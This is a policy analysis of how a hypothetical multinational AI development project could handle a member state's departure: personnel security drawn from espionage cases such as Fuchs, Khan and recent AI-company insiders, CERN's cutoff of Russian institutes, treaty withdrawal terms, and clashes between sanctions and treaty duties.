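Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. Britain cleared him for its atomic bomb project in 1941 and made him a citizen, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), from the British government's history blog. MI5, the domestic security service, already had a report that he was a communist but discounted it because it came from Nazi officials. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to work for the Soviet Union to 1942, after that first clearance.

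When Fuchs joined the American project in 1943, General Groves relied on a British assurance that British security had cleared the whole team. The Americans did not receive the evidence behind that assurance. Fuchs went on to Los Alamos, where he worked on the plutonium bomb and passed its design to the Soviet Union. In 1947, when he was a senior scientist at Britain's atomic research centre, the United States approved him for another visit about two weeks after Britain requested it.

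Decoded Soviet messages exposed Fuchs in 1949, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in 1950. The Nuclear Museum cites estimates that his information brought the first Soviet test forward by one to two years. His arrest also helped end talks on renewing American nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain then introduced "positive vetting", in which investigators look into a person's life and beliefs instead of only checking existing files.

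In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering company that was a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, the centrifuge company. Dutch officials had cleared him only for less sensitive work, but his employer soon took him to the enrichment plant at Almelo. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks there translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge.

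By then Khan had already offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, a few months after India's nuclear test in May 1974. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported that he suspected Khan. The company moved Khan to other work in 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December with centrifuge designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had not been properly served.

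Britain's check on Fuchs failed because officials discounted a warning, while the Dutch check on Khan failed because his employer ignored the limits on his access. Both men received their first clearance before they offered to spy, so even a perfect initial check might have passed them. A joint project should repeat its checks, especially after a political shock such as India's 1974 nuclear test. It should also apply the same access limits to subcontractors, since Germany lost centrifuge designs through a Dutch company it did not control.

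### CERN and its Russian scientists

CERN is the best recent example of separating people from their government. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council of member states suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, according to *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (Physics Today, 2024). In June 2022 the council decided to end cooperation when the current agreements expired. According to CERN, these agreements last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' written notice. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024.

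The decision applied to scientists based on their institute, not their nationality. Its text, reproduced in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, exempts "scientists of Russian nationality affiliated with other institutes", so a Russian physicist at a German university kept access while one at a Moscow university lost it. According to Meduza (2024), scientists from Russian institutes who already held CERN passes in mid-2022 could use them until the end of November 2024, but CERN issued no new passes to those institutes.

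This gave people more than two years to find another employer. Before the deadline, a CERN spokesman told Dawn that the decision affected fewer than 500 scientists, out of a community of about 17,000, and that around 90 Russians had moved to other laboratories. The day before cooperation ended, The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported that fewer than 350 were still affiliated with Russian institutes, most of them living outside the Geneva area.

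A joint AI project could copy CERN's rule, but it would have to end access sooner. CERN publishes its research, so it lost little by letting people stay until 2024. If the example project's training methods were 18 months ahead of published ones, two more years of access would give B's laboratories the whole lead. Changing employers also removes only one kind of influence. If an engineer moves from a ministry in B to a university in C, B's government may still be able to put pressure on them through parents who live in B.

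### Insiders at AI companies

Recent cases at AI companies show that an employee can take valuable information without any break between governments. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

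On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years' supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. His fine was $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

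Google had records of Ding's uploads but did not discover the uploads until December 2023, more than a year after he began. OpenAI found a hidden recorder within days. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the device was behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI traced it to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, and dismissed him. The company has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

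Alfozan is charged with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November 2026 and could receive up to five years in prison, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). A judge released him on a $1 million bond later that month and said "There is no spy story" in the case so far, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His trial begins on 20 January 2027.

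Prosecutors allege that the Saudi government first paid for his family's flights home and that a Saudi military official later rebooked them. The defence says the official is a relative by marriage. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his entire bail, which the judge found "problematic", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Governments often help citizens in trouble abroad, so such help is weak evidence of spying. After a break with B, the project would see many similarly ambiguous signs.

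A third case involves two American companies, xAI and OpenAI. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had admitted in writing to stealing secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI. By February 2026 the FBI was also investigating Li. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that case for good in June 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* explains. A joint project would therefore find it hard to stop a competitor from hiring its former staff and benefiting from their experience.

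Citizenship would have been a poor guide in other cases. For example, a check that looked only for Russians would have missed Peter Williams, an Australian manager at an American defence contractor. He received 87 months in prison for selling software for cyberattacks to a Russian broker, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

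### The first week, month and year

The project would need to prepare all of the following measures before a break.

| Tool | First week | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Stop accepting new clearances from B | Interview people in the most sensitive jobs again | Repeat the checks for those jobs, whatever the holder's citizenship |
| Access by role | Suspend access for staff on loan from B | Decide on each person's access individually and give reasons | Make sure no task depends only on B's citizens |
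| Logging | Copy the logs to a site outside B and search recent months | Investigate unusual copying | Keep checking samples |
| Two-person rule | Pair people from different members for critical actions | Train more people to act as the second person | Drop the rule where it only slows work |
| Cooling-off period | Start paid leave for people who resign | Agree which jobs they may take | End the leave as their knowledge becomes outdated |
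| Residence and employment | Promise direct staff that they keep their jobs and visas | Issue permits and help families move | Offer permanent posts |

The project needs its own vetting office, with investigators from several members. National clearances would count as evidence, but the office would see the reasons behind them and make the final decision. If a member refused to share its intelligence files on someone, the office could limit that person's access until it had made its own inquiries, which the United States failed to do with Fuchs.

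Even good interviews will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose the project employs 300 citizens of B, three of whom would pass secrets to B, and interviews identify 80 percent of such people but wrongly flag 10 percent of everyone else. The office would suspect about 32 people, of whom only two or three would pass secrets. It should therefore respond to suspicion by checking the logs more closely and temporarily limiting the person's access, rather than by dismissing them.

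The order of the first week's steps matters because closing an account can cause damage. A Chinese software developer in the United States planted code that locked out other users when his employer disabled his account. He received four years in prison, and the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* puts the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The project should first save a clean copy of its code and checkpoints outside B, then look for programs that depend on individual accounts, and only then begin closing accounts. It cannot wait that long to restrict the most dangerous permissions, such as exporting weights, so it could suspend those for everyone for a few days, which would also avoid singling out B's citizens.

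A two-person rule requires a second person to approve actions such as exporting weights or changing the main training code. If one employee in 100 is disloyal, the chance that two randomly chosen employees are both disloyal is one in 10,000. If pressure from B raises the rate among its citizens to one in ten, the chance rises to one in 100 for two of B's citizens, but only to one in 1,000 for a citizen of B paired with someone from another member. The second person must also understand the work well enough to notice something wrong, so the project has to train people from different members in the same tasks.

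During a cooling-off period, the project pays people who leave to stay away from competing work. If 40 of B's citizens knew the post-training methods well, paying each of them €300,000 for a year would cost €12 million, or about 0.1 percent of the project's budget. The period has to outlast the project's lead, so six months would be enough for a four-month lead but not for an 18-month one. The main difficulty is enforcement. B's courts would be very unlikely to punish an engineer for coming home to help B, and California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Paid leave would therefore work mainly for people who want to stay on good terms with the project.

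An offer of a job and a home is more likely to keep B's citizens from going back. In 1992 the US Congress set aside up to 750 immigrant visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union, with no job offer required. Two years later, an international centre in Moscow began paying former weapons scientists to do civilian research, to give them less reason to work for other governments. A joint project would need host members to approve work and residence permits in advance, because an engineer whose visa depends on B's membership may have only weeks to decide whether to go back. The project would also need A's export licence to keep covering these people after B left.

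Moscow recalled its specialists from China in 1960, and they left within weeks. B could recall its staff on loan just as fast, so the project should make its offers to them in the first days too. It should let them accept privately and keep them away from sensitive work until the vetting office has interviewed them.

### Fairness, talent and relatives at home

Critics could fairly call any rule aimed at B's citizens discriminatory. CERN's approach doesn't test for nationality, but it can still punish people for where they work. According to Index on Censorship, the *Journal of Molecular Structure* stopped considering manuscripts from scientists at Russian institutions in 2022, whatever their nationality, and a later editor dropped the policy. Such a ban treats a scientist who opposes the war but cannot leave the same as one who supports it.

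The project can reduce this unfairness by assessing how B could pressure each person. An A citizen with a house and elderly parents in B may be easier to pressure than a B citizen who left as a child. The project should give written reasons for its decisions on access and let staff appeal to people from more than one member. B's citizens would probably still face closer checks than others, because more of them have ties to B. Closer checks are easier to justify for the few jobs with access to the weights or the training code than for the whole staff.

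Strict rules can also drive away people the project needs. The British team at Los Alamos was tiny, but according to a documentary quoted by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, "their small numbers belie their importance". If the United States had excluded the team, it would have kept out Fuchs but lost the others' work. Leading American AI laboratories depend even more on people born abroad.

Excluding staff can even strengthen the adversary. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over suspected communist links. The US government kept him from leaving for five years, partly in the hope that his knowledge would become outdated, and then let him go to China, where he went on to lead the missile programme. The project should compare the danger of keeping B's best engineers with what they could do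 for B if they went home.

Pressure on relatives is the hardest problem, because even a loyal employee may give in to it. The project could offer to move close family in the first month, but some will refuse and B may stop others at the border. Staff also need a safe way to report threats. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for safety concerns in which a representative speaks for the employee, who stays anonymous to everyone else. Staff could use the same channel to report pressure from governments.

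Staff should also be able to give up sensitive access at any time, on full pay and without explaining why. An engineer who no longer has access can truthfully tell B's officials that they have nothing to hand over. The two-person rule partly protects staff who keep their access, because B gains less by threatening someone who cannot export the weights alone.

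## Exit terms

The project can offer jobs to B's citizens without asking B, but the terms B accepted when it joined determine what it still owes after leaving and what it may keep. The founders have to write these exit terms into the treaty at the start, because members are unlikely to agree on them once one has decided to leave. The terms need to cover the minimum stay, notice, debts, property, access to models, continuing duties, disputes and return.

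### If the treaty has no exit clause

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets the default rules. Under Article 54, a state can leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. Article 70 frees a state that leaves from future duties but preserves the rights and obligations that arose before it left.

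If the example project had no exit clause, B would still owe any unpaid contributions from earlier years but nothing for later ones. B's liability for a ten-year electricity contract that the project signed while B was a member would be harder to settle. B could argue that it had promised only yearly contributions, and the others could reply that B had voted for the contract. Article 70 does not clearly support either argument.

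The others would also struggle to remove B for breaking the treaty. Article 60 lets them end the treaty with B after a serious breach, but only if they are unanimous, so E could protect B by refusing to agree. They would normally have to notify B and wait three months. If B objected and talks failed, another year would pass before anyone could start non-binding conciliation.

Governments sometimes leave without a clear right to do so. The constitution of the World Health Organization has no withdrawal clause. When the Soviet Union announced in 1949 that it was leaving, the organisation treated it as an inactive member until it returned in the 1950s.

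MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project, published by Forethought, has no withdrawal clause, so its members would have to rely on the default rules of treaty law. A founder could argue that an interim treaty implies a right to leave. The others could answer that members promise not to train frontier models on their own, and that this promise means little if any member can leave. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, which sets out the default rules, although it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law.

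The draft provides for renegotiation, but that could leave a member worse off. According to Forethought's history, Intelsat's interim agreements required the definitive agreements that followed to safeguard members' investments. The AGI draft has no such guarantee, and holders of two-thirds of the votes could amend it. A small founder might therefore face new terms it voted against, with no clear right to leave.

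### Minimum stay and notice

| Agreement | Earliest notice | Time from notice to exit | What the leaver still owes | What the leaver keeps or receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Seven years after the treaty took effect | 12 to 24 months | The withdrawal clause does not specify | No share of any later surplus |
| ITER | Ten years after the treaty took effect; never for the host | 12 to 24 months | Its full construction share, and a share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation | Its licences to project knowledge |
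| International Space Station | Any time | At least 12 months | The partners negotiate | The partners negotiate |
| Intelsat (from 1973) | Any time | Three months | Its share of capital for contracts approved before notice | The value of its investment share |

The minimum stays at CERN and ITER keep members from withdrawing during the costly years of construction. But CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) and the ITER Agreement both count the years from when the treaty took effect rather than from the day a member joins. CERN's seven years ended in 1961 and ITER's ten in 2017, so a country that joined either today could give notice almost at once. CERN's council can also set a separate minimum period for each research programme and limit spending during it. A joint AI project should count its minimum stay from the day each member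 joins. Ten years would be too long, since a government can hardly predict what it will want from AI that far ahead.

ITER bans its host, the European Union, from withdrawing, which makes sense because nobody can move the reactor. In the example project, the same rule would bind A, B and C, which together pay 80 percent of the budget and might refuse to join because of it. The rule would also make any host's departure a breach of the treaty, which could make that host less willing to help move the chips.

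At both CERN and ITER, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice. The wait therefore ranges from about one year, for notice given in late December, to almost two, for notice given in January. Under a similar rule at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, the United States gave notice on 28 December 1983 and left a year later. A notice period of a fixed number of months would be fairer and easier to plan for.

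Intelsat's three-month notice period was very short. The government of Taiwan, listed as the Republic of China, gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December, according to the United Nations treaty record. Intelsat could manage with so little notice because its satellites kept working no matter which member left. Finke recommends four months for an agreement to limit AI, so that its members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Of 86 international agreements in a study he cites, about 28 percent had notice periods shorter than four months. A joint AI project needs longer notice because it has to replace whatever the departing member supplied.

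A member can also use notice as a threat. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. The United States in effect gave UNESCO a year to reform before withdrawing. In its final letter to the organisation, reproduced in *United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, the US government regretted not seeing evidence that could have persuaded it to "rescind or modify" its decision.

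In March 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003, it announced that only one day of the notice period remained. An AI treaty should require a member that suspends or cancels its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

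An Intelsat member lost its vote and its seat in every Intelsat body as soon as its notice of withdrawal arrived, according to the text in the space law collection of JAXA, Japan's space agency. This was a good rule because it kept departing members from influencing decisions they would not have to live with. An AI project could do the same, and also end the departing member's access to new code and weights on the day its notice arrives.

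### Debts and property

Intelsat treated a member's capital much like shares in a company. Each member's financial interest was its investment share multiplied by the value of the whole system. A member with 4 percent of a $1 billion system had a claim to $40 million, from which Intelsat could deduct what the member owed. Intelsat repaid a departing member over about the same period in which the other members recovered their capital, so it did not have to find the money at once.

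Britain got less generous terms for its stake in the European Investment Bank when it left the European Union. It was to get back its €3.5 billion of paid-in capital in 12 yearly instalments, with no share of the bank's accumulated profits. Repaying the original sum avoids an argument over valuation. But AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so repaying the original sum would be far too generous for them, and Intelsat's method suits them better.

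Neither method works well for a trained model, because the model soon loses its market value and the departing member may have copied it anyway. The simplest rule is to pay the departing member for equipment but not for models or know-how.

Some debts last much longer than equipment. CERN owes its present and former staff about 10 billion Swiss francs in pensions and health insurance, according to the CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners in case of withdrawal*. The members' contributions have to cover this. If a country that paid a fifth of the budget left, its proportional share would be about 2 billion francs. CERN began to examine its pension guarantee in 1976, but its management did not give the council a paper on what departing members owe until December 2012. A new project can avoid this delay by publishing each member's share of the long-term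 debts every year.

The space station agreement leaves most exit terms to negotiation, and Article 28 (in JAXA's collection) requires the partners only to try to agree on them before a withdrawal takes effect. Canada is the exception, because the agreement calls its contribution "an essential part of the Space Station". If Canada left, it would have to ensure the United States could keep using the Canadian equipment, including the robotic arm, by handing over drawings, software and spare parts. The United States would pay compensation for any equipment it took over.

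An AI project should copy this clause for every critical contribution. The space station partners did not apply it to Russia, whose engines were at least as hard to replace. A state with that much bargaining power may refuse the clause, so it is easier to obtain from members whose departure would do less harm.

### Iran and Eurodif

France and several other European countries founded the company Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant in southern France. Sweden left the following year, and in 1975 its 10 percent share went to Iran, which held it through a company it owned jointly with France. Iran also lent $1 billion for the plant and later paid another $180 million, in return for the right to buy a tenth of the enriched uranium.

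After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government stopped paying and cancelled its nuclear contracts with France. It wanted its loan back, while Eurodif claimed compensation for the broken contracts. When Iran later asked for uranium, France refused to deliver it. France repaid part of the loan in 1986 and 1987, and the two governments reached a final settlement in December 1991. Iran received about $1.6 billion in all, including interest, and kept its indirect share in Eurodif, but received no uranium from the plant.

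Iran's share in the uranium enrichment company Eurodif, its loan and its supply contract were separate, so ending one did not settle the others. A joint AI project could create the same problem if a member bought a share, lent money for a data centre and paid in advance for computing time. The treaty should settle all three in one exit account with a single balance. It should also let the project pay a departing member instead of providing the models or computing time it is owed, because the other members may refuse to supply a government they no longer trust.

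### Britain and Galileo

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its ordinary signal, but its Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces, is restricted. Britain had paid about £1.2 billion towards Galileo, and a British company built the navigation equipment for its first 34 satellites.

European rules from 2011, which Britain had approved as a member, let non-member countries use the encrypted service of the Galileo satellite navigation system only under special agreements. They also required the service's security modules to be made inside the Union. In 2018, while Britain was still a member, the European Commission began to exclude British companies from sensitive contracts that would continue after its departure. The Union also moved a backup security centre from Britain to Spain. Britain asked for its money back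 but did not get it. It considered building its own system for £3–5 billion, then abandoned the plan in 2020.

Galileo lost a large contributor when Britain left, but the Union kept control of the secure service, mainly because the rules for non-members already existed and users needed keys that the Union controlled. The Union also had almost four years to prepare between the referendum and Britain's departure. Britain could not recover its investment or be sure of access, even though it was still an ally. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they should not depend on a project for defence unless the treaty guarantees some access after they leave.

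For an AI project, a fair compromise would be to let a member that leaves on good terms keep using finished models remotely for a limited period. The member should not get new models or the training code. ITER's terms can be more generous, and its members keep their licences to project knowledge after they withdraw.

### Could a treaty make a leaver give up its chips?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest exit terms so far. The agreement would limit AI development rather than create a joint project. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs and monitored chips.

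Article XV of the draft agreement lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". The state must give 12 months' notice and prove during that time that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It has to send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines abroad, or make them permanently unusable. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would apply to many universities as well as the largest companies.

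Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for this and that enforcing it would be difficult. If a former member tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite similar pressure and has continued its programme under sanctions since.

The clause could probably work against a small country that imports its chips and depends on trade with the coalition. It would hardly work against the United States or China, because few governments would risk a war with a nuclear power to remove its data centres. The draft's other options include shut-off switches, chips that need permission from several states, and data centres in third countries. These would have to be in place before any member gave notice of withdrawal.

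A joint project needs to recover only the chips it owns, and it can make a departing member's final payment depend on the return of those chips. The member could keep any chips it had bought for itself, which makes the clause easier to accept.

### How hard leaving should be

In the earlier bargaining model, a threat to leave works only if the member demands more than it would lose by leaving but less than the others would lose. If member B would lose €1 billion by leaving and the others would lose €5 billion, B's threat can work only for a demand between those two amounts.

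| Exit terms | B's loss from leaving | The others' loss | Demands that could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1 billion | €5 billion | Between €1 billion and €5 billion |
| A €1 billion exit charge | €2 billion | €4 billion | Between €2 billion and €4 billion |
| The same charge and a year's notice | €2 billion | €1.5 billion | None |

The charge counts twice, because B loses the money and the others receive it. The last row assumes that a year's notice lets the others avoid €2.5 billion of their loss. Moderate terms can therefore remove most of the power of a threat to leave, at least when the others can replace the member within a year. Notice would help less against D, because its machines would take much longer to replace.

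A very high exit charge would discourage countries from joining. Suppose a government expects to gain €3 billion from membership and has a 26 percent chance of leaving within ten years, as in the earlier calculations. A charge of €5 billion would reduce its expected gain by €1.3 billion, and a charge of €12 billion would eliminate the gain.

A high charge can also keep an unwilling member inside. If staying three more years would cost B a net €1 billion a year, B would pay up to €3 billion to leave. If the charge were €4 billion, B would stay, and it could join D in blocking every major decision. The others might well have preferred to let B leave for €2 billion. Finke sees a related danger in agreements to limit AI, where a state with no plausible way to leave becomes more likely to break the rules.

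Partial exit is one way to reduce this pressure. CERN members choose which programmes to join and pay only for those, as long as they take part in at least one basic programme. A member of an AI project could similarly stop paying for new training runs but keep funding safety testing and sharing the running costs of existing models.

### Selling a share instead of leaving

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model would make leaving even less disruptive. One or more companies would develop AGI, and governments, funds and private investors around the world could buy their shares. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and these might be available only to citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI. A single foreign country's holding might be capped, perhaps at 20 percent.

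If the project were a company with tradable shares, a dissatisfied government could sell its stake. The buyer would pay the government, so the company would lose no capital and nobody would have to value the business during a dispute. The other owners could also see from a falling share price that investors were losing confidence. Bostrom argues that property law is more familiar and perhaps more reliable than rules invented for AGI. The owners' legal protection would still depend on the host government, which could change the law or take over the company.

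Shares in a joint project would be harder to sell because the owner has to keep contributing. In the example project, a 1 percent share costs €0.1 billion a year. If the share's benefits over the next five years are worth €0.9 billion and the payments come to €0.5 billion, a buyer should pay up to €0.4 billion for it. But if a rival's model halves the benefits, the share is worth less than nothing, and B would have to pay someone to take it at the time B is most likely to want to leave.

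Selling a share transfers only money, votes and duties to pay. A buyer of B's share would not bring B's data centres or engineers, and it might be a worse partner. Iran took over Sweden's share in Eurodif and went through a revolution four years later. The other members should therefore be able to buy the share first and to reject an outside buyer. Tradable shares suit E better than A or D, because E contributes mainly money, data and researchers.

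### Terms for the example project

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Minimum stay | Three years from the day a member joins |
| Notice | Twelve months, but a host must keep its sites running for 18. A member that takes back its notice starts again from the beginning |
| Votes | They end on the day of notice |
| Smaller share | With a year's notice, a member may halve its share and lose votes and computing time in proportion |
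| Sale | A member may sell its share if two-thirds of the others, by votes, accept the buyer |
| Debts | The leaver pays its contributions until it leaves, plus its share of pensions and of contracts signed before notice. Its share of contracts cannot exceed one year's contribution |
| Property | The leaver receives its share of the equipment's current value over five years, once it has released the project's chips. It receives nothing for models |
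| Access | Access to new code and weights ends on the day of notice. A leaver that keeps these terms may use finished models remotely for two more years |
| Continuing duties | The leaver keeps project secrets for ten years. It may never pass on a model, use one against members, or run a copy that has not passed the project's safety tests |
| Late payment | Votes and access to new work stop after 90 days. After 180 days, the others may treat the default as notice |
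| Disputes | Experts decide urgent safety questions within five days. Arbitrators decide questions of money within six months, and their decision is binding |
| Return | A former member needs two-thirds of the votes, and pays its share of the investment it missed |

The duty not to use a model against members needs a list of forbidden uses, such as cyberattacks on their power grids. A general promise would leave too much room for argument, as India's promise to use its Canadian reactor peacefully did.

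The five-day limit for safety questions comes from Scher and colleagues, whose draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Existing projects are much slower. ITER allows up to 90 days to start and finish mediation, and its members go to arbitration only if they agree to. CERN's members can take disputes to the International Court of Justice, where cases often take years.

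Suppose B gives notice at the start of the project's fifth year and pays €2.5 billion during the notice year. When B leaves, the project still owes €6 billion under earlier contracts and €0.4 billion in pensions. B's quarter of these debts is €1.6 billion. The project's equipment is worth €8 billion, and B's quarter of that is €2 billion. The project therefore owes B €0.4 billion, or €80 million a year for five years.

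B also hosts project chips worth €2.4 billion. If it refuses to release them, it gives up the €0.4 billion settlement and owes the project €2 billion. The others may never collect that debt, in which case B is €2 billion better off with the chips than with the settlement. The terms give B a financial reason to cooperate only if two years of remote access are worth more than €2 billion to its companies and public services. If the access is worth less, the project would need a deposit from B, held in another country, to cover the difference.

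Now suppose that B stops paying at the start of the fifth year without giving notice. It loses its votes after 90 days, when it owes about €0.6 billion. Under CERN's rule, a member keeps its vote until its arrears exceed the contributions due for the current and previous years, so B could keep voting for two years while its debt grew to €5 billion. CERN's council can also let a member keep its vote if circumstances beyond the member's control prevent it from paying. The example project could use the same exception for a country in a deep recession.

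After 180 days, the other members treat B's default as notice, and B leaves a year later with arrears of about €3.7 billion. With the same debts and equipment as before, it owes the project about €3.3 billion. But if nobody can collect the money, B ends up €2.1 billion better off than if it had left properly, because it avoids the €2.5 billion it would have paid during a notice year and gives up a settlement of only €0.4 billion. Here too, B's main reason to pay is to keep its access to the models.

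If B is only short of money, halving its share would be better for everyone than B leaving. B would pay €1.25 billion a year and keep hosting its data centres. The others would have to replace €1.25 billion a year, instead of €2.5 billion a year and 30 percent of the compute.

A member that leaves may also want to come back. Spain left CERN at the end of 1968 and rejoined in 1983. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003, left again, and returned in 2023, when it agreed to pay more than $600 million in arrears. In 2025 it announced that it would leave once more. CERN requires new members to contribute towards investments that existing members have already paid for, and uses the money to reduce the existing members' contributions. Without such a rule, a country could leave during the expensive years and return when the results were ready.

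If B settled its account, left for two years and then came back, it would have missed €5 billion in contributions. Suppose the project had spent €8 billion in those years on equipment that was still useful. B would pay a quarter of that, €2 billion, and return whatever it had received of the €0.4 billion settlement. It would still have saved €3 billion, but had no vote and no new models for two years. The other members could charge more, although a high price might persuade B to join a rival project.

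## When sanctions and export controls collide with the treaty

The exit terms assume that a departing member and the remaining members can still send each other money and equipment. Sanctions can make that illegal. They can also push out a member that wants to stay and has broken none of the project's rules.

### How a ban removes a member

Suppose E's army occupies part of a neighbouring country that is not a member of the project. Under the treaty, the other members must give E access to models and computing time, and E must pay €0.8 billion a year. A then bans its companies and citizens from dealing with E's government.

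The same day, A's companies close the accounts of E's researchers on the half of the compute that A hosts. B and C have not sanctioned E and can keep serving it at first, but A's chip designer soon warns them that it may not support machines E uses. E then tries to pay its quarterly €0.2 billion through a bank in B, which refuses because it cannot risk losing its business in A's currency.

The exit terms proposed for the example project would make this worse. E would lose its votes once its payment was 90 days late, and after 180 days the other members could treat the default as notice of withdrawal. E would then lose its membership because of A's law, without a vote by the members, even though it had the money and tried to pay.

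### What international law allows

State A has broken the treaty unless it has an excuse that international law recognises. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its own domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

A member's best excuse for breaking the treaty to apply sanctions would be a binding decision of the UN Security Council, because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts duties under the Charter above those in other treaties. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, and Russia is one of them, so the Council could not sanction it in 2022.

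Article 60 would also help A if E seriously breached the project treaty itself. It lets a member specially affected by such a breach suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without the other members' agreement. A could do this if E had stolen weights from A's data centre. Occupying a neighbour violates the UN Charter, not the project treaty, so Article 60 would not apply. The founders could change that by agreeing at the start that an armed attack on any country counts as a serious breach of the project treaty.

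A could also call its ban a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state uses to make another state stop breaking international law. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001. The state must first call on the offender to stop, keep its response proportionate and end it when the offender complies. It must also choose reversible steps as far as possible. Withholding computing time from E would meet this last condition, but giving E's chips to another member probably would not.

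The right to take countermeasures belongs mainly to the injured state, which here is E's neighbour. The Commission left open whether other states may take them too. Many governments that Russia had not attacked acted against it after 2022. This strengthens the case that uninjured states may take countermeasures, but lawyers still disagree.

Finally, the treaty may contain a security exception. The main world trade agreement lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in wartime or another international emergency. The United States has long argued that only the state taking the action can judge whether the exception applies. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel disagreed in a case between Ukraine and Russia. It held that judges can check whether an emergency exists and whether the state is acting in good faith, though it accepted Russia's restrictions.

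A broad exception would let A drop its duties whenever it liked, but A might refuse to join without one. A reasonable compromise would list the permitted reasons, require A to notify the others within two days, and let arbitrators decide whether one of those reasons applied.

Winning such a case may not restore E's access. Iran brought a case against the United States under a 1955 friendship treaty, and in October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to let medicines, food and aircraft safety parts reach Iran despite US sanctions. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

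### What banks and suppliers do

National courts sometimes protect a treaty from a later law. In 1987 the US Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's office at the UN in New York, which conflicted with the host agreement between the United States and the UN. A federal judge kept the office open in 1988 because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the agreement. American courts apply the later law when Congress makes that intention clear.

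Companies rarely wait for a court to decide whether the sanctions or the treaty prevails, because they face penalties at home for breaking sanctions and usually none for ignoring a treaty. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States almost $9 billion for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Penalties that large make banks cautious, and many refuse even legal payments if checking them costs more than the business is worth.

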